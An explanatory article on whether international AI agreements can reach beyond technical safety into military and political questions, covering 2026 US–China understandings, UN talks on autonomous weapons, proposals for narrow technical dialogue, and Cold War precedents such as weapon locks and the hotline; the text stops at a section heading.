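# Whether international agreements on AI can reach beyond technical safety into political and military questions

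## What an AI agreement can cover and how it can bind

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments settle how they will build, test, sell or use AI systems. Some are treaties with legal force, while others are declarations, statements of principle or understandings between leaders. Governments have so far found it easier to agree on testing AI models and reporting accidents than on how armies use AI, who may buy advanced chips, or how fast the technology should advance. People disagree about whether that limit is necessary, wise or only temporary.

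Events in one week of November 2026 fit the pattern only in part. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day, a week-long UN conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The states settled for two more years of talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

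Both events concerned human control, the requirement that people, not machines, make specified decisions, and the United States took part in both. Its delegates in Geneva mentioned the Trump–Xi conversation while hesitating over a binding treaty, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relayed a report from The Guardian. By one side's account, two rival powers agreed on a military question, while the 128 parties to a weapons convention could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Whether agreements on AI can reach beyond technical safety therefore depends a good deal on what counts as an agreement and what "reach" means.

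### Technical, military and political questions

Technical safety measures are steps that make AI systems more reliable and secure, such as testing before release, security standards and incident reporting. For example, ten days before his interview, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government would have to give up a weapon or a sale to do this, or even adopt the other's methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for similar sharing, in which each side passes on some of what it knows about emerging threats and detecting dangerous capabilities, so that each gets better at safety on its own.

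Military questions concern whether and how armed forces may use AI, including in autonomous weapons and in the command of nuclear forces. Of these uses, autonomous weapons have the longest documentary record. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) describes them as systems that combine one or more weapons with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts accepted this wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until the whole text was.

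Political questions, such as chip exports, the pace of AI development, surveillance and human rights, are matters of power and values between states. On 16 November, two days before the summit of Pacific leaders opened in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. This was an export control, a national rule that restricts the sale of goods or technology to other countries, and Washington made it alone. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads for the US government on relations with China, announced the understanding on military AI within five days of the rule. He insisted that the understanding had "nothing to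 do with competition".

That sequence does not fit easily with the view that agreement gets harder as the subject moves from technical safety to military use and then to politics. In Shenzhen the two leaders apparently addressed military decisions while chips stayed outside the bargain. A subject may be easy to agree on because it is technical, but also because neither side expects to give up much.

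The subjects also overlap because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. A test of a model's hacking ability is one example. A developer gives the model a copy of a computer network with weaknesses planted in it and counts how many the model finds and exploits. The developer needs that score to decide what safeguards the model should have before release, so the test is a technical safety measure. An intelligence service would want the same score because a model that breaks into the copy may well be able to break into the real network. A government that sees a high score may decide that foreigners should not have the model, or the chips to build another like it. Bessent reasoned similarly in his interview when he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in use for cyberattacks and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead.

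Sharing a test of a model's hacking ability with a rival is riskier than sharing, for example, a method for catching factual errors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which compares four areas of safety research, raises the problem for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cooperation on these tests could leak sensitive national security information. The same reasoning applies to hacking tests, because a full account of one would show a rival which attacks the tester knows about and which defences it expects to fail. Governments might share the procedure and keep the results secret, though the procedure alone would reveal some information.

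Even proposals for narrow technical talks include subjects with military aspects. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two governments to discuss shared technical risks and exclude export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. The technical risks they list are cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. At least two of these have an obvious military side, so calling them technical is partly a decision about which aspect to discuss.

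### Treaties, promises and checks

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law and is usually a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. But a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to them, so a treaty banning a weapon would not by itself bind a government that makes the weapon and has not joined, however many others have.

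A non-binding commitment is a declaration, statement or set of principles that states endorse without a legal duty to comply. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, which its title does not reliably show. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal obligation, and gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as its example. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

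The Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence). Without a text, it cannot be a treaty as the Vienna Convention defines one. An oral agreement can still bind if the parties intend it to, and the United Nations guide gives a promise from one foreign minister to another as a possible example. But Bessent described what "should" happen and mentioned no legal duty. The safest reading is that the two presidents made a non-binding commitment, whose terms the public knows from an American official's interview.

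Signing most major treaties does not bind a state to their terms. A state that signs subject to ratification shows that it is willing to proceed, and it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. It consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, which gives it time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Even then, the treaty may not be in force. Many treaties among large groups take effect only after a set number of states have consented, and some require particular kinds of state to be among them. A treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could include such a clause so that no state is bound until the countries that build those models have joined.

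Under the consensus rule, any one participating state can block a decision. The law of treaties does not require consensus. Under the Vienna Convention, the default at an international conference is a two-thirds vote, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The expert group's mandate, as reproduced by the United Nations (2025), also requires the group to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", without prejudging what kind of instrument it will be.

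The rule lets any single country stop an agreement, so the final text tends to be one that the least willing state can accept. But it also keeps the military powers in the negotiations, since they know that nothing can pass over their objections. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the powers that were blocking the text can then stay away.

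A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or prior notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The channel that the US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up, for warning each other of serious AI incidents, is one example, because it doesn't require either country to give up any system. Some writers use the term more broadly. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, applies it to exchanging information about AI risks and ways of assessing them, with no agreement expected at that stage.

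Verification is how parties check that others are complying, whether by sending inspectors, exchanging data or watching from satellites. Without these methods, each party must take the others' word or rely on its own spies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. The governments also have yet to settle which operations count as "major" and how much a human must do to count as involved. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour and one who presses "approve" every few seconds are both, in some sense, involved. No inspector could report a violation until the governments had said which level of involvement they required.

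### Three senses of "reach"

When someone claims that an agreement reaches military or political questions, the claim may mean any of three things.

The weakest form is discussion, in which governments put the subject on an agenda and talk about it. In this sense diplomacy reached autonomous weapons long ago. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained after Geneva that states had agreed it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Talk has some value, since governments must agree on what a weapon is before they can limit it, but it does not restrict any army in the meantime.

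A commitment goes further than that, because states declare what they will or will not do, whether in a treaty or in a statement with no legal force. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House put this in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it. Both governments therefore put the affirmation in writing, which they had not done for the Shenzhen understanding when the talks ended. But a commitment may only describe what a state already meant to do. A government that never planned to let software launch its missiles gives up nothing by affirming that a human will decide.

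The most demanding sense in which an agreement can bind is checked conduct, which means that armed forces, ministries or companies act differently because of the agreement and the other parties can tell whether they do. Both conditions matter, because a state might keep its word on human control while its rival, unable to see this, still prepares for the worst.

Whether an agreement is legally binding does not reliably indicate how much it changes behavior or how easily it can be verified. A treaty with no verification may secure little more than a formal commitment. A hotline may involve no legal duty and still change what officials do in a crisis. It is also at least partly easy to check, because a test call shows whether anyone answers, though it is harder to know whether officials would tell the truth in a crisis.

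Two opposed claims about AI diplomacy rest on these distinctions. The first is that narrow technical agreements are the most that rivals can manage, and that they may lead to broader ones. The second is that such agreements leave out what makes AI dangerous between states, which is how they might use it against each other. Some American policymakers start close to the second claim, though not always with a wider treaty in mind. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* observes that they see China itself as the top AI safety risk. Both claims can be true for a time, since the first is mainly about what is feasible and the second about what is sufficient. They conflict over whether narrow agreements lead to broader ones. Governments have reason to be patient about the gaps in narrow agreements if such agreements tend to grow, but if they don't, governments that settle for them may never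 address the dangerous questions.

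## The proposal to keep US–China AI talks technical

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI but did not settle the purpose of the talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a deliberately narrow one. Specialists from the main agencies on each side would meet often to compare how they find, measure and reduce a few dangers in AI models. Neither government would make its actions conditional on the other's, and neither would seek a treaty or even shared norms.

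For each danger on their list (hacking, misuse for weapons and unreliable models), the specialists would share their methods. An American tester might explain how to run a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so its developer can find the weak points. A Chinese engineer might explain how to keep a model inside a closed test environment. Either side could also call the other between meetings about anything urgent.

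The talks would not cover export controls. The specialists could discuss how to secure open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, but the US would not press China to stop releasing them. Almost all Chinese models are open, so China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the US government encourages open models at home. The talks would also exclude Chinese access to the strongest American models. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and some 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, have since joined its project to strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander grant that access might help Chinese defenders, but they think the idea is too politically toxic in Washington to raise.

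Their framework borrows the word "parallel" from Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, who gave his own account nine days later. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to act on AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does. The talks would help each country act more effectively and see more of what the other is doing.

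### Why two rivals might accept so little

The case for keeping the talks technical starts from self-interest. A government that fears terrorists will use a model to design a pathogen has reason to test its own country's models, even if its rival tests nothing. If it would run the tests anyway, its rival doesn't need inspectors to confirm them, which removes much of the verification problem. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, and he expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries.

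Sheehan thinks the two sides should talk, even if each would act anyway, because both lack knowledge. Even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so he cares less about the two governments doing the same things than about both getting better at safety. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer. Chinese regulators have spent four years running a system in which companies must register and test their models, with technical standards that industry experts help to write. Sheehan does not want the US to copy rules that conflict with free speech, but he thinks American officials could learn from how China runs this system.

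Neither side would have to concede anything, either. MacCarthy and Schonander would model any understanding on the statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government had its own reasons for that policy and that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement is an odd precedent for a technical dialogue, since its subject was military.

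Trust might then grow, although the two proposals differ on how much they need it. MacCarthy and Schonander hope that a gradual process will restore a minimum of trust, after which the talks might also cover red lines and limits on releasing models. Sheehan's proposal requires only confidence that the other side understands the dangers. American officials cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that China is testing for some danger, but over several meetings they can tell whether the counterpart has thought hard about it and about safeguards, which is some evidence of what China will do. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, add that Washington and Beijing have kept such dialogues going when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides saw a practical or strategic use for them. One of their models is the two countries' military talks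 on safety at sea, so talks with a narrow scope can still cover military matters.

The proposal is also politically viable in Washington, because members of Congress who want tougher limits on chip sales could support an exchange that leaves those limits alone. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI on Biden's National Security Council and wants much tighter chip controls, accepts a dialogue that deals only with safety. A Chinese scholar cited in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* also calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects where the two countries clearly share the risks.

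Technical exchanges work best when the obstacle is a lack of knowledge. A foreign colleague can help a laboratory that does not know how to test for a dangerous ability. But exchanging methods gives a laboratory no new reason to wait if it already knows how to run the test and skips it because a competitor is about to release a model.

### Which safety research rivals can share

"Best practices" covers activities that carry very different risks. In 2025 Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues compared these activities in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. The Brookings and Carnegie proposals mostly involve coordination.

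Bucknall and colleagues name four ways cooperation could go wrong. It could advance AI everywhere, because some safety methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make models more useful. It could help a rival close the gap with the leader. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI. To estimate how much damage a model could do to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, it could let a hostile partner sabotage the other side, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both use.

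They then judged four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
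| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it mostly confirms what someone has already claimed. For example, a method for checking how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't teach anyone to train a better one. In practice, though, inspectors inside a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner who helped write the checking software might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. They also admit that the methods are immature, which matters because any stricter agreement would depend on verification.

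Protocols are the safest option because they record what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, who should hear about one and how serious it must be before anyone has to report it. They could also set standards for protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy) without revealing how any company protects its own.

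Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer cluster that runs safety experiments can also train harmful systems. Sharing software for organising tests is less risky, and Britain and Singapore have both published some.

MacCarthy and Schonander put model testing at the centre of their proposed exchange, which is awkward because testing methods can also improve models. To find out how much a model can do, testers use techniques that draw out its best performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results so much that some developers built it into their products. A rival who learns a new technique of this kind may get more out of its own models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to develop that ability a way to measure progress.

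These ratings are the authors' judgments and are not based on measurements. They did not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area, and they say that governments need not avoid the riskier ones. American policy has since become more secretive about one of these areas. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Officials also reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to pause publishing its evaluations. American officials seem unlikely to explain to Beijing a benchmark that they withhold from the American public.

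### Where American and Chinese documents agree

Even a safe subject is a poor choice for talks if only one side cares about it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including government rules, company white papers and technical reports on models. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled their differences by discussion. They graded the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence showed the two sides diverging.

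The two countries' documents overlapped strongly on only two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the systems they deal with. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and several other risks, and weak on privacy. The documents agreed less on what to do. Both countries' documents strongly favoured consulting a range of interested groups and using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations, red-teaming, outside audits, watermarks and registration, and weak on liability, risk assessments, disclosure and limits on inputs such as computing power.

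Siddiqui and colleagues therefore proposed dividing the work. Governments would discuss testing for abilities that bear on national security, and how to keep advanced models from non-state groups. Standards bodies would handle reliability, robustness and red-teaming, but only as matters of commercial product safety. Companies would work on labelling AI-generated content, and unofficial dialogues would cover newer ideas such as computing-power thresholds.

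Combined with the ratings of Bucknall and colleagues, this helps to sort MacCarthy and Schonander's list. (The two studies share an author, Saad Siddiqui, so they are not fully independent.) A common standard for reliability looks promising because each country wants one and neither would reveal much by writing it. Hacking and weapons are harder because the countries' concerns overlap only moderately and the tests draw on secrets. Research into ways of checking how much computing power a developer uses carries little risk, but the documents show little shared interest in limiting computing.

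The evidence is also ageing, because Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch. Almost half of the Chinese quotations came from company papers, which do not commit the Chinese government to anything. The researchers acknowledge that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable.

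A survey reported by ChinaTalk asked experts how feasible productive talks would be on each subject. Specialists in US–China relations put only two above 50 per cent: using new models to repair open-source software, and nuclear risk. Only the first fits the technical agenda well. People who take part in unofficial dialogues between the two countries were more hopeful about nearly every subject, perhaps because they have seen such talks work or because they have never had to get a government to sign an agreement.

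### Constraints and red lines

McGuire and Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, both expect more from diplomacy than an exchange of methods. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls for a narrow dialogue now, together with a campaign of "maximum pressure" that closes every gap in the chip controls. Constraints on Chinese AI, and modest ones on American AI, would come in a later agreement, once China had a reason to accept them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as though he wanted the dialogue itself to produce these constraints.

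He reasons that China is about eight months behind the US, believes it can catch up, and so will refuse any limit that would prevent it from doing so. Tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even modest ones, and would comply with an agreement because the US might use its better models to detect violations. Until then, he thinks, any agreement would be impossible to verify, and talks alone will not change China's position.

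MacCarthy and Schonander reply that talks about safety should not become a tool for limiting the capabilities of Chinese models. Sheehan would also keep chips out of the talks, but for a different reason. He thinks a government that adopts safeguards only in return for chips will do so half-heartedly, and he would walk away from the talks if chips were all Chinese officials wanted.

McGuire's prediction about Chinese behaviour is the weakest part of his case. His main example of rivals reaching agreement is from 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a limited test ban nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He attributes those agreements to a shared fright. He gives no case in which a rival accepted limits because it had fallen further behind, and if China concluded it was losing, it might just as easily put everything into catching up. But he is right that the technical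 proposal offers no way to persuade a government that would rather not restrain itself.

Triolo's plan comes closer to military questions. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments define red lines. These would cover hacking with AI, biosecurity, model theft, use by non-state groups and "autonomous military escalation", in which automated systems push a confrontation further than commanders intended. MacCarthy and Schonander say this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

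The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding, both agreed since July, support Triolo's choice of subjects, though neither sets a defined red line. The Shenzhen understanding also weakens, but only slightly, McGuire's view that nuclear command is probably the only military use of AI on which the two sides would hold back. An army can keep a human involved and still use AI for nearly everything else.

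Who attends the talks also matters, both for Triolo's list and for the Brookings one. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the first official talks, in Geneva in 2024, on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. Asia Society's analysts doubt that the American side had the right expertise either. They say that in both governments, the bodies with expertise lack authority. CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot stop a release. China has several bodies that test models, but none has clear power over the security services, the industry ministry and the army. The analysts therefore expect something between a technical exchange and a treaty, with expert channels under political supervision and a few confidence-building measures. They expect it to take at least a year or two to form.

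### What "technical" leaves out

Some critics doubt that anyone can separate technical questions from political ones. According to Project Syndicate's 2024 commentary *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, the two governments meant different things by AI governance. American officials were thinking of particular harms they could manage. China's only binding national rules on AI at the time dealt mainly with controlling content and required chatbots to follow the Communist Party's positions. In Geneva the Chinese side refused to separate AI risks from export controls. Many Chinese experts saw those risks as distant, while the controls were already hurting their industry. Some suspected that American talk of safety was a way to keep China in second place.

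In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, a Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals. It filed the subject under "content security", beside gambling and pornography. American tests for help with chemical weapons measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that refuses to discuss a forbidden subject could pass the Chinese test while still helping a skilled chemist with an innocent-looking request. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to "test for chemical risks" and then measure different things.

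Definitions can be improved, and the scholar in AI Safety in China wants the two sides to discuss terminology. Official Chinese thinking has also changed. Asia Society points to a Chinese safety framework from September 2025 that covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It is harder to keep politics out of the choice of which topics to exclude. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep dangerous abilities away from the public, yet they would leave China's release of open models out of the talks, and they call securing such models an unsolved problem. They may be right that Beijing would refuse to discuss these releases. But the talks would then omit one of the main routes by which a dangerous model could reach the people both governments fear.

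A different worry is that the talks could succeed technically but do harm by leaking knowledge that makes the other side's models more capable. Sheehan would weigh each method before sharing it. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. The figures illustrate the principle, but officials could not calculate them in practice because nobody has a unit for safety, and officials who guard secrets will tend to overestimate the gain in capability. Where sharing details is too risky, he would discuss general approaches instead. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a 2024 list from an American policy institute, includes many topics at that level. Unofficial delegates could, for instance, compare the lessons of national regulation or discuss which risks need international action. These subjects are safer to discuss because they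 are more general, which also makes them less useful to an engineer testing a model.

The proposal's largest omission may be competitive pressure. It does not address the race to build stronger models, the chips they run on, or the reasons companies have for cutting tests short. Sheehan argues that talks could ease the pressure indirectly, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume there are none and hurry. That seems plausible if the information shared is reassuring, but if American officials learned that a Chinese laboratory had skipped an important test, they might hurry more.

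MacCarthy (2026), who co-wrote the proposal, hopes for much more in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, published the same day as the Brookings article. It calls the dialogue an "off-ramp" from the battle for AI supremacy. But a dialogue that excludes chips, open models and access to American systems can hardly end a battle that is largely about those things.

Further technology restrictions could also undermine the dialogue, warn analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. They cite recent restrictions on both sides. Washington has limited imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power equipment. In China, the technology company Alibaba barred its staff from using Anthropic's model Claude after a government database reported an alleged backdoor in it. Experts also disagree about whether chip controls can be kept separate from the safety talks. Domino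 Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes one camp that thinks the talks need firm or tighter controls and another that thinks they need looser ones.

### If a standard became binding

Most of the proposal's advantages depend on its being voluntary, as testing before release shows. Under the June 2026 order, American developers may give their government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they release it. If the US and China made this a treaty duty, they would have to define which models it covered, who ran the tests and what result would stop a release. Each would want proof that the other's companies complied. The US would need a law to replace its voluntary scheme, and the order rejects mandatory licensing. The tests might not change, but failing one could keep a company's model off the market while a foreign competitor sold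 its own. The pace of AI development, which is a political question, would then depend on a technical standard.

Critics of binding agreements fear that honest parties will hold back while others do not. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but warns American officials against signing anything enforceable. It cites Japan, which abandoned the 1922 naval limits in 1934, after the other powers had planned their fleets around them, and the Soviet Union, which secretly built a vast biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. The institute thinks an AI agreement would be worse, since nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that was cheating.

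R Street goes further into politics than MacCarthy and Schonander do in their Brookings proposal, since it accepts voluntary norms, crisis channels and work towards a consensus on military systems that use AI. It objects to the form of an agreement far more than to its subject. Its two examples concern caps and bans on weapons, where a party that cheats gains battleships or pathogens. A party that skips a safety test gains time, perhaps a month or two, and takes on the risk that the test would have caught. The extra time is a real advantage in a close race, but a smaller one than a secret arsenal.

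Supporters of binding rules answer that having no rules has drawbacks too. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) concedes that Beijing cannot be trusted but still calls for a written, verifiable commitment, followed by shared testing standards for autonomous systems and red lines for AI in managing battles. According to this argument, the US and the Soviet Union did not trust each other when they limited nuclear missiles, but both thought that having no agreement was worse. A treaty may also outlast a government, while a best practice that rests on one administration's policy can disappear when that administration leaves. Neither Biden's order on AI nor the Geneva channel survived the change of president.

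As a middle course, countries can write similar rules into their own laws without taking on obligations to each other. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by GCSP, a Geneva security centre, describes early examples. South Korean, Chinese and proposed American rules all single out models trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and New York requires developers to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The article argues that such measures could grow into something larger, because the rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps. It does not show how those rules grew, however, and governments in those fields mostly wanted the same result, which makes the process harder to repeat between two states that each hope to win with AI.

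A voluntary standard can also become legally binding, even if the people who wrote it did not intend that. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international technical standards in place of domestic ones, so that governments cannot favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese actors have used this rule to make foreign companies in China follow telecommunications standards that those actors had promoted, though the researchers call such misuse the exception. If an international body adopted a procedure for testing AI models, a government might enforce it against foreign developers in the same way. The engineers who wrote the procedure would then have settled a trade question between rivals, even if trade was never on their agenda.

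## Safety cooperation between nuclear rivals: locks, hotlines and naval rules

The best precedent for narrow agreements between rivals comes from the Cold War. While the United States and the Soviet Union built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other, they also cooperated to keep those weapons from going off by mistake. Between 1962 and 1972, the Americans let Moscow learn about a lock for nuclear weapons, and the two governments set up an emergency hotline between their capitals, promised to report nuclear accidents and wrote rules for warships that met at sea. These measures removed no weapons, but they all concerned military matters, which is evidence against the idea that rivals must avoid military subjects to cooperate.

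### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The crew that guards or carries the weapon cannot set it off without a code, which their superiors keep until they decide to use it. The lock is meant to stop a rogue officer or a thief from detonating the weapon.

The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war that neither government had chosen. The Americans could share the idea without handing over a device. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech that Soviet officials could read. Soviet engineers who knew roughly what the locks did could design their own without telling the Americans anything about Soviet warheads.

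RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, attributes the success partly to earlier contact between experts on the two sides. China and Pakistan had no such history with the United States, which RAND says hindered sharing with them even though other circumstances tended to favour it.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why such help succeeds or fails by comparing cases in which the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that Ding singled out two factors, how complex the technology was and how far the two sides trusted each other.

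An outsider can understand a simple lock on a nuclear weapon from a general description, but engineers have to build a more advanced one into the weapon. Advice on how to do that leads to questions about the weapon's design, and the answers might show a rival how the warhead works or how to disable it. Specialists are unlikely to discuss these details unless they already trust each other.

American and Chinese specialists had met, but mostly to discuss subjects other than weapon locks. Siegfried Hecker, who once directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. Their weapons laboratories made contact in the 1990s, but those exchanges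 ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Any help with locks would have required the two sides to discuss warheads.

Civil cooperation lasted longer but did not widen. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject. In July 2026 it helped bring experts together at the centre for an unofficial dialogue.

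Ding's explanation fits these events, but there are only a few cases, and they differ in more than trust. The Soviet arsenal could destroy the United States, while the Chinese one was far smaller, so Americans had a more urgent reason to care about Soviet locks.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviet government wanted. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that within eight months the two governments had reached an agreement to fix this.

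In 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union both included better communication between leaders in their draft treaties on general disarmament. But Moscow would not separate the proposal from the rest of its disarmament programme, much as Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024 would not separate AI risks from export controls. In December 1962 the United States proposed agreeing on the hotline separately. The Soviet Union accepted the following April, to Washington's surprise.

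The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required little of either government beyond keeping its end of the line working and delivering incoming messages promptly to its leader. An annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Moscow would write in Russian and Washington in English, so each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed its own alphabet. The memorandum did not oblige either leader to use the line, to reply or to tell the truth.

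US and Soviet leaders have used the hotline both to calm a crisis and to apply pressure. They exchanged twenty messages during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, when they backed opposite sides. President Lyndon Johnson tried to assure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, then threatened over the line to take military action unless Israel stopped within hours, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. An official American history printed with the hotline memorandum mentions only that Washington used the line to prevent misunderstanding of its fleet movements. Both accounts may be accurate, but Miller's account shows the risk better, since the hotline briefly made the crisis worse.

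In 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message whose purpose, he wrote, was "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he sent his harshest message in office over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against hacking the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The two governments have kept the line open since 1963, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, replacing teleprinters with fax machines and then email. It may have lasted because it costs little and leaves both leaders free to say what they like.

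### Reporting nuclear accidents

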